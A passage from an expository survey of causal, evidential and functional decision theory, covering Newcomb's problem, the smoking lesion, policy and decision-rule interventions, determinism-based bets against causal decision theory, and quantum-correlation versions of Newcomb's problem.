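The philosopher Huw Price accepts the intuition that you should put the sticker on your own present, and revises the notion of cause to fit it. As Gallow reports, Price holds that causation depends on the agent's perspective, and that by placing the sticker you cause Santa to have given you the toy. On this view, the pregnancy case has an arrow from smoking to the genetic condition, so the condition is no longer a non-effect. That removes the conflict with the exogeneity axiom, but it has a serious drawback,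 which is that the arrow would exist for the woman who had heard the oracle and not for a doctor who had already tested for the condition.

### Setting the foreknown effect as well

Stern's *Guide* proposes a third procedure, which treats the foreknown effect as though another intervention had brought it about. The woman calculates P(G|do(a), do(B)) instead of P(G|do(a), B). If something sets the birth weight independently of both smoking and the condition, the weight is no longer evidence about either, and the probability of the condition stays at 0.1. With even prior odds of smoking, the three procedures give these results:

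| Procedure | P(G) if she smokes | P(G) if she abstains | Is low weight certain under both acts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervene on the act, then update on low weight (Hitchcock) | 0.357 | 0.847 | Yes |
| Update on low weight, then intervene on the act (Gallow) | 0.503 | 0.503 | No |
| Intervene on both the act and the weight (Stern) | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |

Stern's procedure keeps the foreknowledge true under both acts without making smoking good news. The woman should believe what her evidence supports, but set aside the possibilities in which her own choice causes the low weight. She does not have to believe that the weight has an independent cause. Stern bases this on Frank Ramsey's 1929 claim that people who are deliberating must treat their present choice as irrelevant to anything they regard as settled. Usually only past events are settled, but an oracle can settle future ones too.

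Chance Indifference gives Stern a second reason. Suppose smoking and abstaining were equally likely before the oracle spoke. Smoking makes low weight more likely, so the news of low weight raises the probability of smoking to 140/199, or about 70%. The two options no longer have equal chances, so the choice is no longer genuine if the woman takes the news at face value. Chance Transparency would not give this result, since she could be certain that her chance of smoking was now about 70%.

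The procedure works well when the knowledge comes from outside the model. Suppose a medical study models smoking, future lung damage and cancer, with smoking causing cancer only by blackening the lungs. A patient has just learned that their lungs are already black and will stay that way. The model has no variable for the present state of the lungs, so the patient has to enter the news as a fact about future lung damage. If the model also contains a gene that blackens the lungs and protects against cancer, conditioning on black lungs would make abstaining look like evidence of the gene. Setting the lungs to black avoids this and is accurate, because the patient's next choice does not affect whether they are black.

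This reasoning is much less convincing when the choice itself may cause the foreknown effect. Suppose an oracle tells a healthy person that their lungs will blacken. Stern thinks they may as well smoke, since the damage will happen anyway. Gallow imagines that nothing besides smoking is at all likely to blacken lungs. If a friend hears the oracle, smokes and dies of cancer, the choice to smoke caused the death. The friend knew that their lungs would blacken, but not that this would happen whatever they did.

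Gallow has a simpler counterexample. You may take either $1 or $100, and an oracle says that in ten minutes you will be $100 richer. Stern's procedure holds this prediction fixed even when you consider taking the $1, so both options have the same value and you may choose either. Stern replies that if you are certain the oracle's news results from your present choice, that choice is not genuine and the norms of rational choice do not apply to it, so it doesn't matter which you take. This reply makes the procedure consistent, but it rules out the judgement most people would make, that taking the $1 was a mistake.

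The figure of 0.1 in the table causes another problem. Suppose the pregnant woman can also buy a treatment that costs 20 units of utility and prevents the entire loss of 100 if the baby has the condition. Birth weight is not an effect of buying the treatment, so if she considers that choice alone, she updates on the low weight as usual. The probability of the condition is then at least 0.357, so the treatment is worth buying. But if she decides about smoking and the treatment together, birth weight is an effect of the combined choice. Under Stern's procedure, the probability is then 0.1, and the treatment is not worth buying.

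## Predictions based on the agent's decision procedure

So far, every intervention has set the act, which comes after the predictor has filled the boxes. Suppose that someone could instead set the players' dispositions before the predictor examines them. In the standard example, 95% of players with a one-boxing disposition find the million, and the 10% who act out of character collect the extra $1,000:

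EU(do(C=1)) = 0.95 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $950,100

For a two-boxing disposition, the result is

EU(do(C=2)) = 0.05 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $50,900

Setting the act favours two-boxing by $1,000, but setting the disposition favours one-boxing by $899,200. The exogeneity axiom holds in both cases because it covers only the non-effects of the variable we set. The prediction is an effect of the disposition but not of the act.

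CDT agents can recognize this difference between Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem. *Functional Decision Theory* describes offering such an agent two binding commitments, one to take one box, which takes effect before the prediction, and one not to smoke in the lesion case. The agent should accept the first because it makes the million more likely, and refuse the second because it doesn't change whether the agent has the lesion.

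The best combination, worth $951,000, is to have a one-boxing disposition and then take both boxes. A one-boxing disposition is therefore worth having even for someone who thinks that taking both boxes is the better act. The remaining dispute is over which variable a player already facing the boxes should regard as theirs to set. Several proposals use a variable D that lies upstream of the act. Their graphs of Newcomb's problem all contain the arrows D → A, D → S, A → U and S → U, but they differ in what D represents.

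### Deciding before the prediction

In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, Spohn takes D to be the decision, which he distinguishes from the act. The decision is a state of mind, made up of beliefs and desires, that ends in an intention. Spohn had defended taking both boxes since the 1970s and still accepts CDT, but now argues that CDT recommends taking one box if the decision comes early enough.

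A puzzle that the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983 illustrates this idea. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and the payment depends only on the scan. If you leave the decision until noon, you have no reason to drink, because the scan is over. If you decide before midnight, your decision causes both the scan result and the drinking. Deciding to drink then brings $10,000 and a few unpleasant hours, which is better than getting neither. Spohn counts refusing to reconsider as part of having decided.

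Spohn draws two graphs of Newcomb's problem. In the first, an unknown factor X influences both the decision and the prediction (X → D → A and X → S), so the tickle defence applies and a player who knows their own decision should take both boxes. In the second, the decision itself causes both the act and the prediction (D → A and D → S), so deciding to take one box makes the million more likely. The smoking lesion fits the first graph. If the desire to smoke itself caused cancer by a route other than smoking, the second graph would apply, and it would be better not to have the desire.

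Spohn calls these graphs reflexive because they include the agent's own decision, D, which ordinary decision graphs leave out. To recover an ordinary graph, Spohn removes D. The act and the prediction still depend on each other, so the reduced graph needs an arrow between them. If the arrow ran from the prediction to the act, intervening on the act would delete it, and the model would lose the influence of D. Spohn therefore draws it from the act to the prediction, even though the prediction came first. This "shadow arrow" represents the hidden common cause and does not imply backward causation. In the reduced graph, P(s|do(a)) equals P(s|a). If players always act as they decided and the predictor identifies their decisions with 95% accuracy, taking one box has an expected value of $950,000 and taking both has an expected value of $51,000.

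### Intervening on the output of a function

*Functional Decision Theory*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, treats D as the output of a mathematical function. On their view, a player's deliberation computes a function from beliefs and goals to acts, and a good predictor has to somehow work out what the same function yields. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world that both display 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither influences the other. The calculators would agree even if two civilisations with no common history had built them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both displays "subjunctively depend" on the function.

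Functional decision theory (FDT) evaluates acts with the formula

EU(a) = E(U|do(F(x)=a))

where F(x) is the output of the agent's decision function when the agent has observed x. With a 99% accurate predictor, setting the output to one box makes the million 99% likely and gives $990,000. Setting it to both boxes gives $11,000. In the lesion case, no arrow runs from the function to the cancer, so FDT recommends smoking. It therefore treats lesions and predictors differently, whereas CDT ignores both correlations and EDT, without a tickle, follows both. Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, defend the theory with further cases, including one in which they consider a causally dominated act to be the best choice.

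MacDermott and colleagues make D a decision rule, which specifies how the agent responds to each possible observation. In their mechanised causal graphs, every ordinary variable is paired with a node for the mechanism that generates it, and the decision rule is the mechanism behind the act. In Newcomb's problem, the rule influences the act directly and the prediction through the predictor's mechanism. Intervening on the rule therefore changes both the act and the prediction, while intervening on the act leaves the prediction unchanged.

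The two interventions also correspond to different experiments. We could learn the effects of acts by assigning acts at random in a way the predictor could not foresee, and the effects of rules by assigning rules at random before the predictor examines anyone.

Even "the agent's decision rule" can be ambiguous. Suppose two programs with identical source code play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. We could change what the code does in one program only, which MacDermott and colleagues call a physical intervention, or change what it does wherever it runs, which they call a logical intervention. Only the logical intervention affects the other program's choice. An agent does better by defecting under a physical intervention and by cooperating under a logical one.

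### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes separates two changes that are easy to confuse. In the version that MacDermott and colleagues use, the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the player to take one box upon seeing that the million is there. A policy, or decision rule, has to cover both things the player might see. For a predictor that is 99% accurate, the four possible policies have these values:

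| If the million is there | If it is not | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | $10,010 |

The best policy leaves a visible $1,000 behind, yet a player who can already see the million does better by taking both boxes. Choosing a policy instead of an act does not remove this conflict if the player also conditions on what they see. Once the million is certain, no policy can make it more likely, so the policy of taking both boxes again pays more. To get the values in the table, the player has to intervene on the rule and also leave the observation out of the calculation. MacDermott and colleagues call theories that do this updateless, and FDT is one of them. When an FDT agent sees the million, it intervenes on F(full), the output for that observation,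 instead of conditioning on the million being there, and imagines that a different output would probably have left the box empty.

MacDermott and colleagues compare six ways of calculating expected utility:

| Calculation | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Two identical programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the act and the observation (EDT) | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Intervene on the act, given the observation (CDT) | Both | Both | Defect |
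| As for CDT, with logical causation | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Condition on the rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Intervene on the rule | One box | One box | Defect |
| Intervene on the rule, with logical causation (FDT) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

FDT's advice about transparent boxes therefore comes from ignoring the observation, and its advice about identical programs comes from its notion of causation.

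The predictor in this version must forecast the player's response to one observation. If it forecast the act itself, a player could resolve to take one box if the million was missing and both if it was there, which would make every forecast wrong. The graph would also contain a cycle from prediction to act and back to prediction, which is avoided if the prediction depends on the player's rule instead.

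### Enforcing a decision theory

In Sjölander's graph, D is the agent's decision theory, separate from background traits. Those traits influence D, and both influence the agent's beliefs about the problem, which influence the act. D also has a direct arrow to the prediction because a predictor might detect effects of the decision theory, perhaps in eye movements or brain activity.

Sjölander asks which theory a policy-maker should promote. Let x be the small prize and z the large one. If everyone follows theory d, the average payoff is

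EU(do(D=d)) = x × P(A=2|do(D=d)) + z × P(S=1|do(D=d))

CDT agents all take both boxes, and EDT agents all take one if the predictor is accurate enough. So

EU(do(D=CDT)) = x + z × P(S=1|do(D=CDT))

EU(do(D=EDT)) = z × P(S=1|do(D=EDT))

Write Δ for the effect of the decision theory on the prediction:

Δ = P(S=1|do(D=EDT)) − P(S=1|do(D=CDT))

Enforcing CDT instead of EDT then changes the average payoff by x − zΔ. CDT does better when Δ is below x/z (0.001 with the usual prizes), and EDT does better when Δ is above that.

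EDT's own condition for taking one box has the same threshold but concerns a different quantity. Suppose the predictor uses only age and education, and expects half the population to take one box. It may be quite accurate, because these traits influence which theory people follow. But teaching everyone a new theory would not change their age or past education, so Δ is zero. Enforcing CDT then yields $501,000 per person, and enforcing EDT yields $500,000. If the predictor instead detects the theory itself with 95% accuracy, Δ is 0.9, and enforcing CDT yields $51,000 per person, while enforcing EDT yields $950,000.

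"Enforcing" a theory assumes that the policy-maker sets D for the whole population, regardless of people's background traits, before the predictor examines them. It also assumes that everyone then follows the theory exactly and has correct beliefs about the quantities it uses. The assumption of correct beliefs is strange for EDT, because once everyone takes one box, there are no two-boxers to compare them with. EDT agents have to keep using conditional probabilities from the mixed population that existed before the policy.

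Sjölander also proves that, with correct beliefs, enforcing CDT is at least as good as enforcing EDT in any problem where the theory affects utility only through the act. This result doesn't cover Newcomb's problem if D influences the prediction. Some other theory may be better to enforce than both CDT and EDT. Suppose a theory makes people take both boxes with probability p, and the predictor expects both with probability p². The average payoff is highest when p is 0.0005, but it is only 25 cents more than the payoff from always one-boxing.

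### A predictor that simulates the player

The proposals so far affect the prediction by intervening on something other than the act. If the predictor works by simulation, intervening on the act itself may be enough. Neal, who recommends taking both boxes when the predictor relies on statistics, argues that nearly perfect prediction would require scanning a player's brain and simulating their upcoming deliberation. If the simulated player is conscious and has almost the same thoughts as the real one, a deliberating player can't tell whether they are real or simulated.

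A real player who takes one box instead of two gives up $1,000. A simulated player who does so causes the predictor to put in the million, which the real player then receives. Neal assumes that deliberators consider both possibilities equally likely and want the real player to do well. CDT's margin in favour of one box is then

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

CDT's margin in favor of one box does not depend on how accurate the simulation is. EDT's margin is $999,000 × R, where R is the predictor's accuracy, because EDT also counts the choice as evidence of what the other deliberator does. Both theories recommend one box. The deliberator is unsure whether the causal graph contains an arrow from their act to the prediction, and averages over the two possibilities. With these prizes, CDT recommends one box whenever the probability of being the simulation is above 1/1001.

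The argument depends more heavily on its other assumptions. If a simulated player did not care about the real one, the simulated player's choice would affect nothing they cared about. A player with this attitude should therefore choose as if real, and CDT would recommend taking both boxes. Neal finds this indifference bizarre in someone who shares the real player's thoughts and may be that player. Someone who believes that simulations have no experiences could also be certain of being real, and Neal would then treat the predictor like one that relies on statistics.

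Quantum theory rules out a perfect copy of a brain, and nobody knows whether an approximate copy would predict a person's choices well. A program on an ordinary computer would be easy to copy exactly, but Neal considers a problem about such a program different from the standard one about human players.

### What a player facing the boxes can still choose

Most players first hear about Newcomb's problem after the boxes have been filled, when it is too late to decide before the prediction. Spohn concedes that this may be the weak point of the account, but replies that people can have made up their minds without ever having considered the question, just as they believed there were no polar bears in Africa before anyone asked. A player who deliberates may discover an existing commitment to one box, which the predictor had already observed. Neal objects, as he does to Viger and colleagues, that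 people can change their minds. Spohn could answer that anyone open to reconsidering had not decided, and that a good predictor would have noticed. But then the advice to take one box helps only players who were already going to follow it.

The objection is sharper when the player knows what the predictor did. William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) gives an extreme case. A player must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn the player to death, and the right one costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the player and put the bomb in the left box because the simulated player chose the right one. The predictor makes only one error in a trillion trillion predictions. FDT recommends taking the left box, because if the player's decision function had that output, the simulated player would have chosen left too, and there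 would almost certainly be no bomb. MacAskill replies that someone who knows the outcome of every act should choose the act with the best outcome.

Schwarz, who reviewed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, raises a similar complaint in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In one example, someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, but FDT advises against paying because people who never pay seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz answers that this person is already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option. In another example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. FDT tells him to have children because, if it advised against it, he would probably not exist.

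Defenders reply that we should judge the policy rather than the single case. For anyone who values their life at less than $100 trillion trillion, a policy of taking the left box costs less on average than paying $100 every time. Abram Demski, commenting on MacAskill's post, argues that a decision problem should specify how agents get into it, and that we should evaluate policies over everything that could have happened. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) compares the bomb to ransomware. Criminals who can predict which companies will refuse to pay have no reason to attack those companies. A company that always refuses will lose its data if the criminals ever misjudge it, but its policy deters the attacks they would otherwise have made.

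This shows that the policy is a good one to have, which is consistent with CDT. MacAskill suggests using CDT to assess acts and characters separately, so the right act may be one that the right sort of person would not perform. To conclude that the act is rational because the policy is good, Yudkowsky and Soares need a further principle, that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act in advance, it is also rational to perform the act without having bound oneself. The dispute is about whether that principle holds. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) traces the long disagreement between academic decision theorists and FDT's supporters to a difference of this kind in the questions they are asking.

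### Which processes count as the same procedure

Applying FDT also requires knowing whether the predictor is computing the player's decision function. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about this. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means the same abroad as it does here, but the same function if it means the opposite there, and nothing in the machinery settles which meaning is correct.

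A predictor may also predict without computing anything like the player's function. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, it can base its predictions on where players come from. FDT would presumably treat this as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes, although the usual intuition for taking one box does not depend on how the predictor works. If we gradually turned this predictor into one that models the player's reasoning, FDT's advice would have to switch at some arbitrary point.

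*Pragmatic FDT* replaces sameness with a practical test. The agent follows CDT's recommendation unless it finds an exploitable correspondence between its own decision process and another process. Two processes correspond if relabelling the inputs and outputs of one turns it into the other, so the two calculators correspond. To find a correspondence, the agent can compare code, search for inputs on which the processes differ, or run randomised trials to learn whether a predictor tracks decisions or only something correlated with them, such as a gene. Under this test, players should take one box if the predictor simulates them and both boxes if it relies on nationality.

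The test also makes the switch less arbitrary, because the agent weights each correspondence by its probability. Suppose a player gives probability π to a perfect correspondence and otherwise expects the prediction not to vary with their choice. Taking one box instead of two then gains $1,000,000 × π − $1,000, so the advice changes to one-boxing once π exceeds 0.001. As the predictor becomes more sophisticated, π can rise gradually, and the expected utilities change gradually with it. This answers the charge of arbitrariness but not MacAskill's point about the nationality predictor. Anyone who would take one box regardless of the predictor's method relies on EDT's reasoning, which FDT does not capture.

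### Interventions on mathematical facts

A decision function's outputs are mathematically necessary. If F(x) is "both boxes", then supposing that it is "one box" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Schwarz points out that mathematicians make impossible suppositions in proofs by contradiction, but that anything follows from them. If the function had a different output, the opaque box would contain a million, and it would also contain nothing. An agent who kept believing the axioms of arithmetic under such a supposition would have incoherent probabilities, because those axioms imply that the supposition is false. It is also unclear which other facts to hold fixed, such as the function's outputs in other decision problems.

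Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions and take the graph as given. They reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about statements nobody has proved or refuted, and that FDT needs only a narrow range of suppositions, about how predictions would change if the agent's function had another output. The first reply is weak, because being unsure whether a statement is true is different from supposing it is false while knowing it is true. The second may be enough in simple cases, where people can see what a competent predictor would have done.

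Another response is to give up the mathematical reading. Schwarz asks why the agent should not suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box here", which could be true or false. Spohn's decisions, Sjölander's decision theories and the physical decision rules of MacDermott and colleagues are also states of an agent that could have been different, so Pearl's operator applies to them in the usual way. These physical versions are enough for Newcomb's problem because the agent's state comes before the prediction and can influence it. They do not make two identical programs cooperate, because changing one program does not change the other.

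For that case, MacDermott and colleagues suggest conditioning on the decision rule without intervening on anything. This gives the same recommendations as FDT in all three problems in their table and needs only ordinary conditional probabilities. They expect it to differ from FDT only in problems that some philosophers consider badly defined, such as the smoking lesion.

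## Deterministic laws and quantum correlations

When we suppose that a function has a different output, we have to decide what else to hold fixed. We have to decide the same thing when we suppose that someone acts differently, if the past and the laws of nature together determine everything that happens. Arif Ahmed used the possibility of determinism to construct two bets that CDT seems to get wrong.

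### Betting on the past

You can raise your arm or keep it down. Let N be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, combined with the actual laws of nature, guarantees that you keep it down. You are certain that determinism is true and that you cannot influence the past or the laws. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives these payoffs:

| | N is true | N is false |
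|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

N is not an effect of the act, so by the exogeneity axiom it has the same probability p under both interventions. CDT values raising your arm at 11p − 1 dollars and keeping it down at 11p − 10 dollars, so it recommends raising your arm by a margin of $9, whatever p is. But you know that N is true exactly when you keep your arm down, so you are certain to lose $1 if you raise it and to win $1 if you don't. EDT conditions on the act and therefore recommends keeping your arm down. Kment agrees, and compares raising it to betting that you are not making that very bet.

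CDT's figures depend on the $10 and the −$10, which you are certain you will not receive. To see how they enter the calculation, let c be the state in which N is true, so that P(raise|c) = 0. The truncated factorisation gives

P(c, u|do(raise)) = P(c) × P(u|raise, c)

The intervention removes the factor P(raise|c), so it does not matter that this factor is zero. But we cannot get the last factor, P(u|raise, c), by conditioning, because that would mean dividing zero by zero. Rule 2 and the back-door formula do not help, since they also condition on the act and c together. Schenone's theorems avoid the problem by assuming that no combination of values has probability zero. Pearl's models get the missing value from an equation that specifies the utility for every pair of inputs, including pairs that never occur.

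Our trust in that equation should depend on why the pair never occurs. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem each player's disposition fixes their act. A player disposed to take both boxes never takes just one, but we know what would happen if a twitch made them do so. N, however, covers the whole state of the universe, so it already includes any twitch. You could raise your arm while N was true only if something broke the actual laws, and you are certain that nothing does.

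### Betting on the laws

In Ahmed's other bet, you can assert or deny a deterministic theory D. You are confident that D is true, and you want only to say something true. The obvious choice is to assert D, but a leading version of CDT recommends denying it. To work out what would happen if you acted differently, this version holds the past fixed and allows a small breach of the laws.

Suppose D is true and you are going to deny it. Given the same past, you could have asserted D only if D had been false, so your assertion would have been false. If D is true and you are going to assert it, a denial would have been true for the same reason. Suppose also that D has probability 0.9, that you are equally likely to assert or deny it whether or not it is true, and that if D is false, it would be false whatever you said. An assertion would then be true only if D is true and you are going to assert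 it, which has probability 0.45. A denial would be true in that case and also if D is false, which gives a probability of 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55.

The do-formula avoids this result because D is a non-effect. Its probability is therefore 0.9 under both acts, and asserting it is better. However, the formula holds both the past and the laws fixed, and Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, shows that this creates a difficulty. In Elga's version, D is the proposition that the laws have no exceptions, and you endorse it by raising your hand. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that you raise your hand. A companion problem pays a large prize if H is true and a small bonus for keeping your hand down. It has the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with H in place of a favourable prediction.

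A defender of CDT will want to endorse D in the betting problem and keep the hand down in the companion problem. Let P₁ be your probabilities on the supposition that you raise your hand, and P₂ your probabilities on the supposition that you do not. If impossible combinations get no weight, the two choices together require

P₁(D) ≤ P₁(H) ≤ P₂(H) ≤ P₂(not D) < P₁(D)

which is a contradiction. The first step holds because H must be true if D is true and your hand goes up. The second is what it takes for the small bonus to win however large the prize is. The third holds because D must be false if H is true and your hand stays down. The last is what makes endorsing D the better bet.

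The do-formula recommends both choices only because it gives weight to impossible combinations. Suppose D has a probability of 0.9 and H an independent probability of 0.5. H and D together entail that the hand goes up, but under do(keep the hand down) their combination keeps its probability of 0.45. Nearly half the weight is then on a contradiction, and the same is true under do(raise the hand). Williamson and Sandgren openly accept something similar in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*. They attribute the problem to the standard account of "what would happen if" and suggest either adding impossible worlds to it or redescribing the problematic decisions.

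### Changing what stays fixed

Another option is to let the past vary. Cian Dorr argues that if determinism is true and you had acted differently, the past would have been different too. As Schwarz points out, a version of CDT built on such conditionals agrees with Ahmed about the bets. Kment replies with a bet that has the same payoffs but is on a proposition about the past state that actually obtained, together with whatever the laws are. If the laws stay fixed, so does the truth of this proposition, and the theory again recommends a certain loss. Gallow has proposed an account on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different. In *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, Schwarz is not convinced that it succeeds.

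Sandgren and Williamson keep the past and the laws fixed but exclude any outcome that an act could produce only by breaking a law. This handles the bet on the past, since winning $10 is such an outcome. Kment's counterexample adds a coin tossed yesterday, with a 40% chance of heads. Raising your arm wins $1 if N is true or the coin landed heads, and keeping it down wins $1 if N is true and the coin landed tails. Either act can now lead to winning or losing without breaking a law, so their rule excludes no outcomes and recommends raising your arm. But if you raise it, N is false and you win only with heads, a 40% chance, whereas if you keep it down, N is true and you win with tails, a 60% chance. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon also doubts that the rule always recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as Sandgren and Williamson intend.

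James Joyce defends CDT differently, by arguing that if a deterministic theory is true, only one of your options is open to you, so you do not face a choice. You should therefore evaluate your options on the assumption that the theory is false, however confident you are in it. This resembles the claim that norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. Kment imagines choosing between two bets when you are almost certain of determinism. The first pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. The second loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 if it is false. Joyce's reasoning seems to recommend the second bet, which is a bad one because you would almost certainly lose $1,000,000.

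### Different probabilities in different problems

Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* argues that Elga's proof does not count against CDT because the proof uses the same probabilities in both problems. CDT agents update their probabilities for their own acts as they deliberate, and different prizes change those probabilities in different ways. In the betting problem, an agent who becomes surer of raising the hand also becomes surer of H. In the companion problem, the agent becomes surer of keeping the hand down, and H becomes less probable. No single set of probabilities supports both choices, but an agent can start both problems with the same probabilities and have different ones when it acts.

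Suppose the agent faces both problems at once and their payoffs are added together. The small bonus is $1,000, and the bet on D pays $2,000. Keeping the hand down no longer dominates, so CDT does not automatically recommend it. An agent who becomes sure of raising the hand will regard the $2,000 as nearly certain and worth more than the bonus. Fusco would permit raising the hand, on the principle that an act is acceptable if, as the agent becomes certain of performing it, no other act looks better.

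This answers the objection about the pair of choices but not a second result of Elga's, which concerns a single set of probabilities. If D is more likely than not, and impossible combinations get no weight, then supposing an act cannot leave the probabilities of both H and D unchanged. By the chain above, P₁(D) is at most P₂(not D), so D can have the same probability under both acts only if that probability is at most one half. Fusco replies that agents can decide what to do without settling whether the past or the laws would have been different. But for an agent who uses the exogeneity axiom, asking which would have been different is asking which non-effects the axiom covers.

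### Whether determinism should change the decision rule

Kment makes the right decision rule depend on what the agent believes about determinism. You should hold fixed every fact that your decision does not affect, and evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. It follows that you should use EDT to the extent that you think those facts determine your act, and CDT to the extent that you think they do not. In the notation used here,

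value(a) = w × EU(a, if determined) + (1 − w) × EU(do(a), if not determined)

where w is your probability that the act is determined, given that the facts outside your influence permit a. The rule recommends keeping your arm down in the bet on the past, where w is 1.

Usually it also recommends asserting a deterministic theory you believe, but Kment describes an exception. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the theory is true and the past makes you deny it, a 10% chance that it is true and the past makes you assert it, and a 30% chance that it is false and you are free to do either. The theory is 70% likely to be true, but you can assert it only in the second and third cases, where the probability that it is true is one quarter. You can deny it only in the first and third cases, where the probability that it is false is one third, so denial is better.

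Kment's rule resembles the average of CDT and EDT weighted by the agent's confidence of intervening, but its recommendations can differ from that average's. In Stern's example of a predictor whose 5% error rate is due to irreducible chance, players cannot intervene, and Stern recommends taking one box. Kment's rule recommends taking both, because the facts outside the player's influence permit either act.

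With a 99% accurate predictor, under the rule, someone certain that their act is not determined should take both boxes, and someone certain that it is should take one. If the two acts are equally likely, and the predictor is equally accurate whether or not determinism is true, they should take one box once they give determinism a probability above about 0.2%.

The rule's recommendation also changes abruptly. Under the rule, a player who is certain that the past makes one of the acts 99.99% likely, but does not guarantee it, should take both boxes. If the player became certain that the past guarantees one of the acts, the rule would recommend taking only one box. Kment answers that this jump is unsurprising, because the probability of the million, given that taking one box is possible, also jumps from 0.5 to 0.99. This explains the jump, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts that this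 is the right probability to use. A further problem is that the rule agrees with EDT in the smoking lesion case when the smoker is certain of determinism and has no tickle, so it recommends that this smoker quit.

### Entangled particles

Unlike determinism, which raises a problem about acts that have too many causes, quantum mechanics raises one about correlations that seem to have too few. Physicists can prepare two particles together in an entangled state, send them far apart and measure both so quickly that not even light could carry a signal between the measurements. Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper, in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, describe an arrangement in which each particle enters a device that has three settings and outputs yes or no. Both outputs are equally likely on any setting. The two devices' outputs always match if their settings are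 the same, and match 25% of the time if the settings differ.

If the experimenters choose settings at random, the correlation cannot come from identical instructions that the particles carried from their source, with one answer for each setting. With three settings and only two possible answers, at least two of the instructions must be the same, so answers on different settings would match at least a third of the time, not a quarter. In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved more generally that no such common cause screens off the correlation, even one that fixes only the chances of each answer. Experiments have repeatedly confirmed the quantum predictions.

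### Cavalcanti's game

Cavalcanti turns these correlations into a version of Newcomb's problem. Alice, in Amsterdam, has a long row of sealed boxes, and Charlie has a matching row in Brisbane. Every box has a red and a green button, and pressing one releases a marble marked +1 or −1. Alice and Charlie each press one button on every box, and the host multiplies the numbers from each matching pair. He then averages the products for each combination of colours and calculates

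F = (red, red) + (red, green) + (green, red) − (green, green)

Alice wins $1,000,000 if F is above 2.8 and nothing otherwise. Alternatively, she can decline to play and take $1,000.

The host says that each box already contains a red and a green marble. Call the numbers on Alice's marbles r and g, and those on Charlie's r′ and g′. Each pair of boxes then contributes

r(r′ + g′) + g(r′ − g′)

One bracket is always zero and the other is 2 or −2, so the total is 2 or −2. If the buttons players press are unrelated to the numbers on the marbles, F should be at most about 2 in a long row. Yet nearly everyone who plays wins. The host explains that the boxes predicted which buttons people would press and numbered the marbles to match. A laboratory could run the same game with entangled particles, for which F can reach 2√2, or about 2.83.

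EDT recommends playing, because people who play almost always win. CDT's recommendation depends on what explains the correlations:

| Hypothesis | Explanation | CDT recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlocal causation | Measuring one particle influences the other at a distance | Playing |
| Retrocausation | The choice of setting influences the particles' earlier state | Playing |
| Superdeterminism | The choice of setting and the particles' state have a common cause | Taking the $1,000 |
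| Acausal correlation | The correlation is lawful but has no causal explanation | Taking the $1,000, according to Cavalcanti |

Under superdeterminism, the game has the causal structure of Newcomb's problem. Few physicists believe superdeterminism, because it requires a common cause linking the particles to whatever the experimenters used to choose settings, even a measurement of radiation from the early universe.

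### The independence of measurement settings

Bell's argument needs an assumption about how the settings are chosen. Write x and y for the two settings and λ for the hidden variables, meaning whatever facts about the particles help to cause the results. The assumption is

P(λ|x, y) = P(λ)

Some physicists call this "free will" or "no retrocausality". Cavalcanti prefers the neutral name "statistical independence". It has the form of an exogeneity condition, and we can split it into two:

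P(λ|x, y) = P(λ|do(x), do(y))

P(λ|do(x), do(y)) = P(λ)

The first equation means that the settings are unconfounded with the hidden variables, and the second is the exogeneity axiom. Under superdeterminism, the first equation fails but the second still holds. A CDT agent needs only the second, so the agent averages over λ as if the settings were independent of it, gets a limit of 2 for F, and declines to play. Under retrocausation, the settings affect λ, so the axiom no longer applies to it.

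The tickle defence fails here for physical reasons. Alice cannot solve the problem by learning more about herself or the boxes, because the marbles vanish if anyone opens a box. For real particles, Cavalcanti argues that an agent who knew the hidden variables could send signals faster than light. Alice also cannot learn which hypothesis is true from other players' winnings, since all four hypotheses predict the same results.

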